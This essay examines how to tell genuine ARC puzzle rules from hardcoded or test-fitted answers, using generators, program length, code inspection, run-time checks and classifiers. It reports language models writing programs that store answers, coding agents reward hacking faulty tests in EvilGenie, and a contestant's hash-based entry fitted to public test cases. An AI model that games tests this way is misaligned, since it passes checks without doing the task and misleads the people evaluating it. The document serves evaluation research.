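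The function for this task first picks parameters at random. Each rectangle gets a position and sides of two to seven cells, and may get a hole. If the rectangles are too close together, or the holes cover fewer than six cells in total, the function picks again. It then draws the input and output together. Since the positions of the holes are already set, it can leave them cyan in the input and paint them yellow in the output without detecting them. For this reason, Moffitt found most generators much easier to write than a solution to the same task.

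To validate each generator, Moffitt worked out by hand the parameters that make it reproduce every original pair, including the test pairs. For the first pair of task 543a7ed5, these parameters specify three rectangles and one hole. All 400 generators pass this check, which anyone can repeat with a command in Moffitt's repository.

Validation guards against generators that are too narrow by checking that they can reproduce the original pairs. If the function for 543a7ed5 drew only solid rectangles, a program that ignored holes would pass on all its examples, but the function would fail validation. However, validation supplies the parameters instead of choosing them randomly, so it doesn't show that the generator's random examples are as varied as the original pairs.

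### How many examples are enough?

Moffitt used ARC-GEN to check entries in the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship for hardcoding. The check used 100,000 examples, or about 250 per task, and a program had to get every example for its task right to be eligible.

If a program is right on a share q of a generator's examples, it passes n independent examples with probability qⁿ.

| Share right (q) | Passes 3 examples | Passes 250 | Passes 3,000 |
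|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 73% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 78% | 5% |

An ARC task usually has three demonstration pairs, and a program can easily fit that few by accident. *MADIL* reports 21 training tasks on which the method found a rule that fitted the demonstration pairs but was wrong on at least one test input. The risk is higher when there are fewer pairs or when the search allows longer expressions.

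A table of answers rarely passes even one new example. On random 3 by 3 grids, `lookup` is right about one time in a thousand. Programs that are nearly right are harder to detect. With 250 examples, the chance of passing them all falls below 5% only if the program is wrong on more than 1.2% of inputs. If 400 programs were each right on 99% of inputs, about 32 would still pass. Detecting an error rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 examples, and no practical number would detect a version of `mirror` with a single stored exception.

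### When a correct program fails

A program can also fail a fresh example without storing any answers. This one correctly mirrors every grid with three columns:

```python
def narrow(grid):
    return [[c, b, a] for a, b, c in grid]
```

`narrow` crashes on grids that the mirror generator produces with `size=5`. The demonstration pairs are all 3 by 3, so they don't show whether a solution should handle larger grids.

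Michael Hodel's generator RE-ARC covers the same 400 tasks as ARC-GEN but deliberately widens the range of inputs. For 543a7ed5, it varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the grid size. A third generator, BARC, covers only 108 of the tasks. RE-ARC and BARC both include reference programs that carry out the rules, and Moffitt ran these on the other generators' examples. The table shows how many tasks the programs passed.

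| Programs | BARC's examples | RE-ARC's examples | ARC-GEN's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARC's (108 tasks) | 108 (100%) | 4 (3.7%) | 108 (100%) |
| RE-ARC's (400 tasks) | 65 (16.25%) | 400 (100%) | 400 (100%) |

A test for hardcoding based on RE-ARC would have flagged 104 of BARC's 108 programs. But all 108 passed on ARC-GEN's examples, which stay close to the originals, so they are very unlikely to be tables of answers. The 3.7% pass rate on RE-ARC also doesn't measure how often the programs were wrong, because the evaluation records only a pass or a fail for each task. A program that is right on 99% of RE-ARC's inputs would probably fail if it had to get hundreds of them right.

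The 16.25% pass rate is low mainly because BARC has no examples for 292 of the 400 tasks. RE-ARC's programs passed on 65 of the 108 tasks that BARC covers, or 60%. Moffitt notes that nearly a third of BARC's generators produce incorrect results, which may explain many of the other failures.

Both sets of programs passed all of ARC-GEN's examples. Those examples came from the random choices that validation bypasses, so the result is good evidence that ARC-GEN seldom rejects a correct program. It doesn't show how many incorrect programs ARC-GEN catches. Moffitt wanted to test it on more incorrect programs, but few were available.

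One contestant's paper, *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop*, says that some generated examples deviated subtly from the original pattern, but doesn't identify any. Outright errors seem unlikely, since RE-ARC's programs agreed with ARC-GEN on all 400 tasks. The differences may instead involve cases that the original pairs don't illustrate.

ARC-GEN's closeness to the original pairs also means that it leaves some differences between programs untested. In Task 261 of the contest, cyan cells turn red and move down one row. Mao quotes a 47-byte program for it, which works like this longer version:

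```python
def shift(grid):
    rows = [grid[-1]] + grid[:-1]
    return [[cell % 3 for cell in row] for row in rows]
```

The program moves the bottom row to the top and replaces each value with its remainder after division by 3, which turns 8 (cyan) into 2 (red). A coloured cell in the bottom row would reappear at the top. ARC-GEN never puts one there, and its drawing code would crash if it did, so none of the original pairs contains such a cell either. The program therefore passes every example ARC-GEN generates. It stores no answers, but it relies on the bottom row having no coloured cells, which a person solving the task might not consider part of the rule.

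### Entries fitted to the test examples

The qⁿ calculation assumes that the program does not depend on the examples used to test it, which was not true of every entry in the championship. The full set of 100,000 examples is public, and Mao's team put both examples and generator code into its prompts.

lydxn, in *fun with magic hashes in python*, describes an entry fitted to the test examples. lydxn's team finished second in the championship, where the server checked each solution to Task 48 against 270 fixed cases. The input for this task contains two red blocks and some cyan cells. The output is a single cell, which is cyan if a cyan path connects the blocks and black if not. An honest program has to look for a path.

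lydxn's 92-byte program never does. It adds up the character codes in the text of the grid and uses the remainder after division by 39 to choose a starting point in a stored string of 39 bytes. It joins the rest of that string to the text of the grid, computes a hash of the result and uses one bit of the hash as the answer.

lydxn chose the 39 bytes so that this bit would be correct for all 270 cases. The starting points divide the cases into groups. A search program began with the group that uses only the last byte and tried values until every case in the group came out right. It then moved to the byte before, going back when no value worked. The search took less than an hour. The finished string has no separate entry for any case, but together its bytes encode all 270 answers.

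On a new grid, the chosen bit is effectively random, so the program should be right about half the time. A program that always answered "cyan" would do better, since "cyan" is correct in 186 of the 270 cases (69%). lydxn's program passed because the 270 examples were available before it was finished. A program with q = 0.5 would have about a 1 in 10⁸¹ chance of passing 270 examples drawn after it was finished.

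Another team, Code Golf International, used a similar method in a 95-byte program. Moffitt had acknowledged that entrants might still hardcode outputs for individual inputs, but thought such programs would be too long to compete. Task 48 is an exception because each of its answers is a single bit, whereas most ARC outputs are whole grids.

It is unclear how many other entries were fitted in this way. On at least a quarter of the tasks, lydxn's team used software that searches for short arithmetic expressions, but that share does not measure how often they hardcoded. An expression found this way can be correct on every input, for example if it gives the right result for all ten colours. According to NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship*, the organisers hoped to collect programs that could serve as "canonical reference solutions" for ARC. The task 48 program cannot serve that purpose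 because it is right only half the time.

### Drawing examples after the deadline

An organiser can prevent this kind of fitting by drawing new examples after entries close. The organisers of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge plan to do so. In the discussion started by marius_binner, they say they will decide the prizes on entirely different neural networks from the same distribution. They will use statistical analysis to choose how many networks they need to separate entries with similar performance.

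ARC-GEN could support the same procedure, since one command in Moffitt's repository generates any number of examples for a task. The organisers would draw only one set, so entrants couldn't keep resubmitting until they got an easy one. But a nearly correct program could fail through bad luck. One that is right on 99.9% of inputs would fail a new set of 250 examples 22% of the time. Entrants could reduce this risk by testing their programs on thousands of examples they generate themselves.

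The contest's 2026 successor, the NeuroGolf Championship, asked for small neural networks instead of Python programs. IJCAI's *Competitions* says the networks had to be "strictly correct". *NeuroGolf 2026*, by the contestant zikuanqi, explains that a network scored zero on a task if it failed any of the original pairs or ARC-GEN examples. The contestant's software downloads the competition data and checks each network before submission, so entrants could again fit their work to examples they had seen.

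A program can fit the visible examples without storing their answers. One of zikuanqi's methods fits 900 weights that determine each output cell's colour from the 3 by 3 block of input cells around it. The same weights apply at every position. Since 250 examples with 10 by 10 grids contain 25,000 output cells, a network that gets them all right almost certainly captures a regularity in the task.

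### Recolouring and rotation

An evaluator without a generator can make new examples by changing the original pairs. In the first pair of the mirror task, replacing colour 1 with colour 4 in both grids gives a new pair:

```
4 0 0      0 0 4
0 2 0  ->  0 2 0
0 0 3      3 0 0
```

`mirror` gives the correct output. `lookup` doesn't recognise the input and returns it unchanged, while `corner` returns the wrong stored grid.

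Rotation does not work for this task. Turning both grids of the original pair a quarter turn clockwise gives

```
0 0 1      3 0 0
0 2 0  ->  0 2 0
3 0 0      0 0 1
```

which is a reflection from top to bottom. `mirror` fails on this pair although it is correct for the original task.

If f is the task's rule and T is the change, the new pair is valid only if f(T(x)) = T(f(x)) for the input x. In other words, changing the grid and then applying the rule must give the same result as applying the rule and then changing the grid. The evaluator therefore has to know the rule before choosing a change. The table applies this test to the mirror rule and to three rules that zikuanqi or Moffitt describe:

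| Rule | Recolouring, with black unchanged | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the grid from left to right | valid | not valid |
| Slide coloured cells to the right until blocked | valid | not valid |
| Put green borders around pink rectangles and fill their holes with yellow | not valid | valid |
| Drop cells of colour 1 onto a wall of colour 5 | not valid | not valid |

Even a valid change is a weaker test than a fresh example from a generator, because it adds no new arrangement of cells. A programmer who expects recolouring can have `lookup` rename the colours in order of appearance, find the matching stored grid and restore the colours. The program would then pass on every recoloured version of the two demonstration pairs but still fail on nearly every other grid.

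An evaluator can also rotate or recolour all the pairs in a task, along with its test input, and rerun the solver. The changed task is valid even if its rule is different, because the solver is given the new demonstration pairs. For example, a half turn and two colour changes convert one of Mao's two line-drawing tasks into the other. Developers also use such changes to produce training data. *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*, a dataset of ARC puzzles, has fields for a puzzle's orientation, its colour changes and the order of its demonstration pairs. A solver that had only memorised a public task's output grid would fail on a recoloured version, but one that had memorised the rule could still adapt it.

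## Does program length separate a rule from stored answers?

A table of answers gets longer with every example it has to reproduce, while a rule keeps the same length however many grids it handles. In the style of a code golf entry, the mirror rule takes 30 bytes:

```python
p=lambda g:[r[::-1]for r in g]
```

A program that stores n 3-by-3 output grids in a plain table takes at least 22 + 26n bytes, even if it can tell the inputs apart by something as simple as their height. That is 100 bytes for three outputs and 6,522 for 250. A penalty on length might therefore discourage stored answers without anyone reading the code.

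### Description length

In algorithmic information theory, the Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that prints the data and stops. A single-colour grid has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most randomly coloured grids can't be printed by a program much shorter than a list of their cells, because there are far fewer short programs than grids.

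No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for all data. A working program only sets an upper limit, because a shorter one may exist. For example, zikuanqi used about 8,129 parameters for a network that splits a grid in two and keeps the cells coloured in both halves, but a later and more general version used about 20.

Program length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in mirror operation, the mirror rule might take two bytes. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. That constant is negligible for a large file, but it can exceed the length of an ARC grid's entire description.

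Minimum description length (MDL), a principle Jorma Rissanen published in 1978, is a practical substitute. A researcher chooses a limited class of models and a way of encoding them, then looks for the model with the shortest total description. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) gives the usual form:

L(M, D) = L(M) + L(D | M).

L(M) is the length of the model M, and L(D | M) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the examples D from M. A programmer can put a stored answer in either the model or the extra information, and it adds to the total length either way.

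*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) calculates description lengths for one task. The output grids have a description length of 1,723 under an initial model that contains no rule, and 53.9 under a model with the correct rule. All of the 53.9 is used to describe the model, because the rule fully determines the outputs.

The method counts each example ten times, which makes a longer model worthwhile when there are few examples. In this task, the rule adds 45 to the length of the output model and shortens the encoded data by 1,714, or by about 171 if each example is counted once. The total is shorter with the rule either way, but with smaller grids or a longer rule, the result could depend on the weighting.

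MDL also provides a prior preference between programs, which the examples cannot. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for something with probability P, so choosing the shortest program is like giving a program of L bits a prior plausibility of 2⁻ᴸ. When golfed in the same way, `corner` takes 75 bytes, 45 more than the mirror rule. This difference of 360 bits would make the mirror rule 2³⁶⁰ times as plausible. Those odds are absurdly high, partly because Python source is an inefficient code, but they favour the right program.

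### 250 outputs and three outputs

Storing 250 random 10 by 10 outputs takes about 10,400 bytes, at about 332 bits each. The Google Code Golf Championship, which offered $100,000 in prizes according to Google's *neurips 2025 code golf* (2025), scored each task as max(1, 2500 − length). A table of this size would have earned one point, while the 58-byte program for the first task earned 2,442.

Real ARC outputs are more regular than random grids, so they take less space to store. In the first task, the program copies a one-colour 3 by 3 pattern into some of the nine blocks of a 9 by 9 grid. The table shows how much space 250 such outputs need, excluding the code that decodes them.

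| Regularity built into the decoder | Bits per output | Bytes for 250 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 269 | 8,409 |
| One colour on black | 84 | 2,630 |
| One pattern, copied into some of the nine blocks | 21 | 662 |
| The pattern also shows which blocks to fill | 12 | 380 |
| The pattern and its colour are those of the input | 0 | 0 |

Each step moves some regularity from the stored data into the decoder, until in the last row the decoder is the rule. A well-compressed table therefore contains much of the rule. Compression also makes the length penalty mild. With a 100-byte decoder, the table in the fourth row would have scored 2,020 points, 83% of the 58-byte program's score.

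With only three outputs, a program that stores them can be shorter than one that computes them. *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* gives the shortest known programs for three other tasks as 47, 99 and 121 bytes. A 121-byte rule is longer than a plain table of three 3 by 3 outputs (100 bytes) but shorter than a table of four (126 bytes). With the usual three demonstration pairs, a solver that selects for short programs could therefore return the table. The contest avoided this by checking each entry on about 250 examples.

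Even 250 examples are too few for program length to separate a rule from stored answers if each answer is tiny. Task 48's 270 one-bit answers take up only 34 bytes, and lydxn's entry stored them in 39 bytes.

### Neural networks scored by size

The 2026 NeuroGolf Championship, which ran from 15 April to 15 July, applied the same principle to neural networks. According to IJCAI, each network was meant to act as "a synthesized program describing a puzzle's mechanics". Godel (2026), a software company that employs a member of the third-place team, reports that Moffitt hosted the contest and that about 3,000 teams took part.

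zikuanqi gives the score for a network that passes every example as

max(1, 25 − ln(memory + parameters)),

with memory in bytes. The logarithm makes this a much gentler penalty than the one in the code golf contest. Doubling a network's cost loses 0.7 points, whether the cost rises from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million.

A table of 250 random 10 by 10 outputs contains 25,000 colour values. If a network stored each value as one parameter, and recognising the input and unpacking the answer brought its total cost to 100,000, it would score 13.5 points. That is about three quarters of the 18.1 points for a network that carries out the rule at a cost of 1,000. In the earlier contest, the equivalent Python table would have scored one point, compared with more than 2,000 for a program that carries out the rule.

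A network that computes the rule can score lower than a table of stored answers. The memory term of the cost includes the intermediate grids a network produces as it runs, and one full-size grid in the contest's format takes 36,000 bytes. zikuanqi wrote a network that finds enclosed areas by repeating a spreading step 58 times. It has about 1,800 parameters, but adding it solved one more task and raised the total score by only 11 points, which implies a cost of about 1.2 million. The hypothetical table would score 2.5 points higher.

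The formula also doesn't count the operations themselves, so a network that only transposes its input gets the maximum of 25 points. When zikuanqi added transposition, two more tasks passed and the score rose by exactly 50 points. A file limit of 1.44 megabytes per network restricts how much an entrant could hide in uncounted parts.

Godel reports that the organisers disqualified around 100 teams after checking the entries, but doesn't give the reasons. There appears to be no public report of a NeuroGolf entry that used stored answers, so the disqualifications are not evidence of hardcoding.

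### Paying for storage in CompressARC

In both contests, length affects the score of a program that somebody has already written. CompressARC, a solver that Liao and Gu built on their scheme for printing the ARC collection with a short program, instead uses description length to find the answer. The printing program may print any grid in place of an unknown output. A program that stores the known grids as text can only fill that gap arbitrarily, but one that is short because it contains the rule will probably fill it with the correct output.

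A search through all programs would take far too long, so CompressARC considers only programs with a fixed structure. For each puzzle, the program contains three sets of numbers:

1. A seed for a random number generator, which produces an array of numbers called z.
2. The weights of a neural network, which turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one.
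3. A second seed, which draws a colour for each cell from those probabilities and is chosen so that all the known grids come out exactly right.

If the network assigns probability p to the correct colour of a cell, that cell adds −log₂ p bits to the second seed. A network that has learned nothing assigns each of the ten colours a probability of 0.1, so a 10 by 10 grid adds the full 332 bits. If the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct colour of every cell, the same grid adds only 1.4 bits.

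Constructing the actual seeds would take exponential time, so CompressARC estimates their lengths. The first seed encodes the information stored in z. Its estimated length is zero when z is plain random noise and grows as the distribution of z departs from noise. This estimate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. CompressARC then adjusts the network and z in 2,000 small steps to reduce the total estimated length of the seeds. Chollet and colleagues report that this takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

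Liao and Gu describe carefully counting the bits in the stored weights, but their main algorithm minimises a total that includes only the two seeds. The network has 76,000 weights, which would take 304,000 bytes at 32 bits each. A program that included them would be much longer than a table of the puzzle's grids.

The network's design limits what the weights can store without adding to the measured program length. By default, the network treats all colours, all orders of the examples, and all rotations and reflections of the grid alike. Information that singles out a particular colour or direction therefore has to come from z, where it adds to that length.

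In puzzle 272f95fa, two pairs of light-blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre. After training, only four of the 18 arrays in z still contained information. They stored the lines' positions and a table matching colours to directions. The table is stored data, but it is part of the rule and also applies to the test grid.

CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and 34.75% of its training tasks, although it had no pretraining and fitted a new network to each puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) puts its score on ARC-AGI-2 at about 4%. For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a common type of image network, on only the demonstration pairs of each evaluation task, and it solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks.

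Description length can't explain all of the difference between 20% and 0.75%, because the two networks have different designs. Liao and Gu built many ARC-like operations into CompressARC's layers, using the training puzzles as a guide. They also weighted errors in the known grids more heavily than a true bit count would. The 2021 method's tenfold weighting has a similar effect, and both suggest that an unadjusted bit count puts too little weight on fitting a handful of examples.

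CompressARC's network design also determines which rules have short descriptions. Puzzle 28e73c20 requires a pattern to continue from the edge of the grid to its centre. The network's layers can extend patterns only over short distances, so CompressARC drew the outer part correctly and guessed the rest. Even a perfect search for the shortest description would not find a rule that the network cannot express.

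### Shorter programs that are wrong

The shortest program that fits the examples may follow a wrong rule. Suppose the mirror task had only its first demonstration pair, which a quarter turn also fits. If the checker accepts tuples as rows, this program performs the turn in 27 bytes, three fewer than the mirror rule:

```python
p=lambda g:[*zip(*g[::-1])]
```

A preference for short programs would choose the turn and fail on the test input.

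People's mistakes on ARC are a less artificial example. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that reproduce wrong answers given by more than 1,700 participants. They had a language model edit a correct program for each task, and kept an edited version only if it produced exactly the grid a participant had drawn. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers they studied.

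In task 94133066, the solver has to copy the contents of a frame after rotating or reflecting them. The correct program tries all eight rotations and reflections and picks the one that matches coloured cells scattered around the frame. The programs for two common wrong answers each apply one fixed transformation, a mirror reflection in one and a half turn in the other, so they don't need fourteen of the correct program's lines.

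Across the whole study, wrong programs were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct program for the training tasks and 24.3% shorter for the evaluation tasks. Part of the difference comes from the procedure, which can remove lines but never add them. To measure that effect, LeGris and colleagues repeated the edits with the correct output as the target. Those programs were only 5.2% shorter for the training tasks and 2.7% shorter for the evaluation tasks.

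Most of these wrong programs would fail a check on the demonstration pairs. Of the wrong answers that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, 20.9% came from programs that fit some of the pairs, and 1.7% from programs that fit all of them. If a program gets any pairs wrong, MDL adds the length of the corrections to the program's length. The 1.7% need no corrections, so MDL would choose the wrong rule whenever one of these programs is shorter than the correct one.

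Pressure to shorten a program can also remove behaviour that the tests don't check. In Task 261, cyan cells turn red and move down a row. The first program in Mao's example, at 152 bytes, recoloured only cyan cells and let those in the bottom row drop off the grid. The 47-byte version lacked both behaviours, but no ARC-GEN example revealed the difference, so it scored 105 more points.

### When length rules out a table

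The 58-byte program for the first task is too short to store the answers. It has 464 bits, while even the tightest table of 250 outputs needs about 3,000 bits, not counting the code to decode it. The program must therefore compute most of its output from the input, but its length doesn't show whether it uses the intended rule.

The same calculation can't show whether lydxn's entry to Task 48 stores its answers, because its 92 bytes are 736 bits, more than enough for 270 one-bit answers. The demonstration pairs of an ordinary ARC task also often contain too little information for program length to rule out stored answers. For example, three random 3 by 3 outputs amount to about 90 bits, or 11 bytes, which is the length of `p=lambda g:` alone.

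A program that exceeds the limit may still compute its answers instead of storing them. Mao's team started with a 208-byte program for a task that others solved in 121 bytes, and both programs computed the answer. A reviewer can't use length to distinguish such a program from a table of stored answers of the same size, so they have to read the code or run it on new inputs.

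## Can hardcoding be found by reading the code?

A solver working on an unseen ARC task has no generator to produce fresh examples for testing its programs. It has only the programs' source code, the demonstration pairs and the test input. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on ARC-AGI-2, argues that precision on the test input matters as much as the share of programs that fit every demonstration pair. Several teams have therefore tried to detect stored answers in the code. A solver may write thousands of programs per task, so most of this checking has to be automated.

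### Searching for the outputs

Pourcel and colleagues propose a simple automated check for SOAR that runs each program and discards it if its source code contains any grid it returns. `lookup` and `corner` fail this check, as does the SOAR program that chooses a stored grid by the size of its input. `mirror` passes because its source code contains no grid.

Pourcel and colleagues write that hardcoded programs can be "easily identified" in this way. They don't report how many programs the filter removed or missed. Their claim may hold only for the kind they had noticed, in which the model copies whole grids from its prompt.

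The search can miss even a whole grid because of its punctuation. One of SOAR's failed programs is for task 0d3d703e, where colours 3, 1 and 2 become 4, 5 and 6 in one of the pairs. The program uses a Python dictionary to match whole input grids to whole output grids, instead of replacing individual colours. It writes these grids with round brackets, while ARC programs normally return grids with square ones, so a search for the exact text would miss them. The software can easily fix this by parsing the source, converting every stored list to one standard form and comparing values instead of characters.

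Trelis describes a harder case from its work on ARC-AGI-2, where a program could store an output in separate blocks, so no single piece of its text would match the whole grid. The software can search for smaller pieces, such as rows, but these also occur in programs that aren't hardcoded. For example, one row of the second mirror output is 0 0 0, which any program that draws on a black background might contain.

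The search can also reject a correct program. Suppose a task's rule is to draw a diagonal cross if the input is its own mirror image, and a plus sign if it is not:

```python
def mark(grid):
    if all(row == row[::-1] for row in grid):
        return [[1,0,1], [0,1,0], [1,0,1]]
    return [[0,1,0], [1,1,1], [0,1,0]]
```

`mark` is right for every possible input, but the filter would reject it because both outputs are in its source. `corner` has the same structure, with one condition and two stored grids, but only the condition in `mark` is the task's rule. A reader can recognise this only by working out the rule from the pairs. Repeated outputs, such as four different inputs leading to only two outputs, are a clue that the rule may call for fixed patterns.

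Task 48 of the code golf contest has one-cell outputs. A program that computes the answer by searching for a path might end with `return [[8]]`, and the filter would reject it. lydxn's entry would probably pass, because it stores its answers in a 39-byte string rather than as grids.

### Counting constants

Software can also look for stored data without knowing the outputs, by counting constants, which are values written directly into the code. The mirror rule needs very few, while a plain lookup table needs one for every cell it stores. The table shows how many numbers are in the source of `mark` and five earlier programs.

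| Program | Numbers in the source | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| `mirror` | 1 | none |
| `packed` | 10 | two |
| `patched` | 13 | one |
| `mark` | 19 | none |
| `corner` | 21 | two |
| `lookup` | 36 | two |

No cut-off on the number of constants sorts these programs correctly, because `mark` has more constants than `packed` or `patched`. Checking the size of the numbers would expose `packed`, which contains 1,020,300 and 44,000,005, while an ARC rule mostly needs colours from 0 to 9 and positions up to 30. But this check would miss `patched`, which contains no number above 5. No list of warning signs can be complete, because, as Moffitt points out, there is no limit to the ways of representing a grid.

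*Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a solver that gives such counts a small weight when scoring programs. A language model revises a population of Python programs, and those with higher scores are more likely to be chosen for revision. Accuracy on the demonstration pairs makes up 90% of the score, and simplicity makes up another 3%. The simplicity score falls as a program uses more constants, more colour values or more code. Imbue found that among programs that solve every demonstration pair, simpler ones had a "slightly better chance" of being right on the test input.

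The remaining 7% comes from a reasoning model that judges how well the program will work on the test inputs. In task 1ae2feb7, a red line divides each of the three demonstration inputs, with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line can fit all three demonstrations and still fail on both test inputs. It stores no answers, so searching the code for output grids won't reveal the fault, but a reader can see that the code needlessly checks for red.

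These weights are small, but they can change the ranking. Imbue's accuracy measure gives 1 for a perfect grid and less than 0.9 for an imperfect one. Suppose a program with a sound rule gets two of three pairs right and misses one cell in the third, while a hardcoded program gets all three right. If the accuracy score is an average over the pairs, the hardcoded program leads by slightly more than 0.03. The reasoning model's verdict is weighted heavily enough to close that gap, while the simplicity score falls just short.

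Imbue's solver, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 95.1% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 88.1% for the model alone. The gain comes from the whole search, so it doesn't measure how accurate the reasoning model's verdicts are.

### Branches and decoding steps

A hardcoded program has to recognise its inputs, so software can look for code that compares the input with specific values, rather than for stored answers. The SOAR program mentioned above checks for four exact grid sizes, and it is hard to think of a rule that would need that particular list.

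A single comparison is weaker evidence of hardcoding. Pourcel and colleagues include a program for task 72ca375d among their example solutions. It finds the largest rectangle of one colour and returns it if it is two cells high and four wide. Otherwise, it cuts out the largest connected shape of the same colour. The model seems to have fitted the size check to a particular example, but everything the program returns comes from the input grid. A search for size checks would flag this program, but SOAR's filter would not, because the program contains no stored grid.

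A program that stores encoded answers has to decode them before it can return them, so software can look for long strings, decompression commands and conversions between number bases, which programs for ordinary ARC rules seldom need. But this check would also flag compressed code golf entries and the hexadecimal version of the mirror rule, so the software also has to decode the string and inspect the contents.

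`packed` passes most of these checks. Its source contains neither output grid, it has fewer constants than `mark`, and it doesn't check the grid's size or contain a long string. Software would catch it by looking for large numbers or for the step that cuts a string of digits into rows, but only if someone had anticipated this kind of encoding.

A text search fails here because the same answer can be written in many ways. A test on a new input still works because it checks only the program's output, and `packed` returns the same grids as `corner`.

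### Watching the program run

Software can record the value of every variable while the program runs and does its own decoding. When `packed` receives the first example input, its variable `s` becomes 001020300, which is the first output written row by row. This alone doesn't show that the answer was stored rather than computed from the input grid, because `mirror` also builds the correct output before returning it.

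Taint tracking, a technique from computer security, can help answer this. It marks the input data and passes the mark on to every value the program calculates from that data. In `mirror`, each output cell is a copy of an input cell, so it carries the mark. In `packed`, the input determines which number the program chooses, but no output cell is copied or calculated from an input cell, so none carries the mark.

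An evaluator can get similar information by changing one input cell at a time and comparing the outputs. The table shows how many of the nine cells in each example input of the mirror task can affect the output when changed alone.

| Program | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| `mirror` | 9 | 9 |
| `lookup` | 9 | 9 |
| `patched` | 9 | 1 |
| `corner` and `packed` | 1 | 1 |
| `mark` | 0 | 0 |

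`corner` and `packed` depend on only one cell. `patched` uses the whole grid on the first input but only one cell on the second, where it returns its stored answer. `lookup` scores nine on both inputs because any change makes it return the altered input instead of the stored output. It still differs from `mirror`, since changing one input cell alters at least three output cells in `lookup` and exactly one in `mirror`.

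`mark` has the lowest count, although it is correct for its task. No single change makes either input symmetrical, so `mark` draws a plus sign every time. Run-time checks can therefore detect hardcoded answers even when they are encoded, but like a text search, they may flag a correct program when the task calls for fixed patterns. Testing on a new symmetrical input with a known correct output would give better evidence, because `mark` would pass and a table of answers would probably fail.

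Running untrusted programs also causes practical problems. Trelis calls this one of the biggest pain points of its project. Time limits stopped infinite loops, but excessive memory use was harder to control, and the software that ran the programs sometimes failed. Solvers have to run their programs on the demonstration pairs anyway, but recording every value would take more time and memory.

### A classifier for ARC-AGI-2 programs

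In this project, Trelis estimated that about 5–20% of programs had hardcoded outputs. The estimate is rough and has no breakdown by model or task. It also depends on which borderline programs count as hardcoded, since the team found hardcoding "more grey than black and white".

Lewis Hemens, who built the team's detector, had argued earlier that year in *ARC-AGI 2025*, writing as lewish (2025), that the distinction between induction and transduction is not well defined. Hemens's examples were reasoning models and models fine-tuned on a puzzle, but programs can be just as hard to classify. `patched` computes one answer and stores the other, so one reviewer might call it hardcoded and another might call it a wrong rule with an exception.

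Borderline programs make it harder to build a detector, because the developer needs reliably labeled examples. The Trelis team "quickly tested" language models and embedding models, and neither helped. An embedding model converts text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Textual similarity may be a poor guide to hardcoding, since `corner` looks much more like `mark` than like `packed`, although `corner` and `packed` always return the same output.

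Hemens then built a small classifier based on features of the code. Trelis's account doesn't list the features, which could include the number of constants or the share of the code taken up by lists. It describes the classifier's precision and recall as "reasonable" but gives no figures. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are hardcoded, and recall is the share of hardcoded programs that are flagged.

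A classifier's precision also depends on how common hardcoding is, as with detectors of reward hacking. A classifier that catches 90% of hardcoded programs and wrongly flags 5% of the others would have a precision of 82% if 20% of programs are hardcoded, but only 49% if 5% are.

Wrongly flagging a program as hardcoded does less harm in training data, where a solver can often do without some good programs, than in the vote, where it can make the solver fail a task. A hardcoded program can also be right, since SOAR's prompt includes the test input and the model may predict the output. Trelis therefore kept flagged programs in the vote at a reduced weight.

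Suppose 30 flagged programs return one grid, eight unflagged programs return another, and all 38 are equally accurate on the demonstration pairs. If each flagged program counts for a tenth of a vote, the unflagged programs' grid wins by 8 to 3. The other grid can still be the solver's second attempt, and on a task with no unflagged candidates it would be the first. Removing the flagged programs would rule out both attempts.

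It is unclear whether the classifier improved the solver. Trelis reports a best score of 1.67% for its Python programs on the semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120, which is too low to measure the effect of a better vote.

### Why model judges did better on contest problems

Language models didn't help Trelis detect hardcoding, but they were the most effective detectors in *EvilGenie*. The difference may be due to borderline cases, which models were used, or what information they received.

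Borderline cases affected GPT-5's error rate in *EvilGenie*. GPT-5 misjudged one of the 290 programs that Codex and Claude Code wrote for problems with sound tests, and four of the 18 they wrote for the nine problems with faulty tests. The benchmark's reviewers thought nearly all of GPT-5's verdicts on those 18 could reasonably be defended.

Two of the four errors were false alarms about programs that calculated the correct answer and then compared it with a list of known results, such as 3065193916293.725. The programs did this because the number of decimal places the tests required varied from case to case. GPT-5 classified them as reward hacking, but the reviewers did not, because the programs had already solved the problem. Searching the source code for outputs would have produced the same false alarms.

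In the other two errors, the judge missed hacks on a problem with an incorrect test. It saw the problem statement and the program but not the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect test could look like an honest mistake.

The choice of model also matters. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks on the problems with sound tests, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 missed none. Trelis doesn't name the models it tried, and it may not have found a good prompt in a quick test. The contest rules would also have limited a judge's role in the vote, since entries had 12 hours on four graphics cards. With 256 programs for each of 120 tasks, a judge would have had to read about 31,000 programs in that time, sharing the hardware with the solver.

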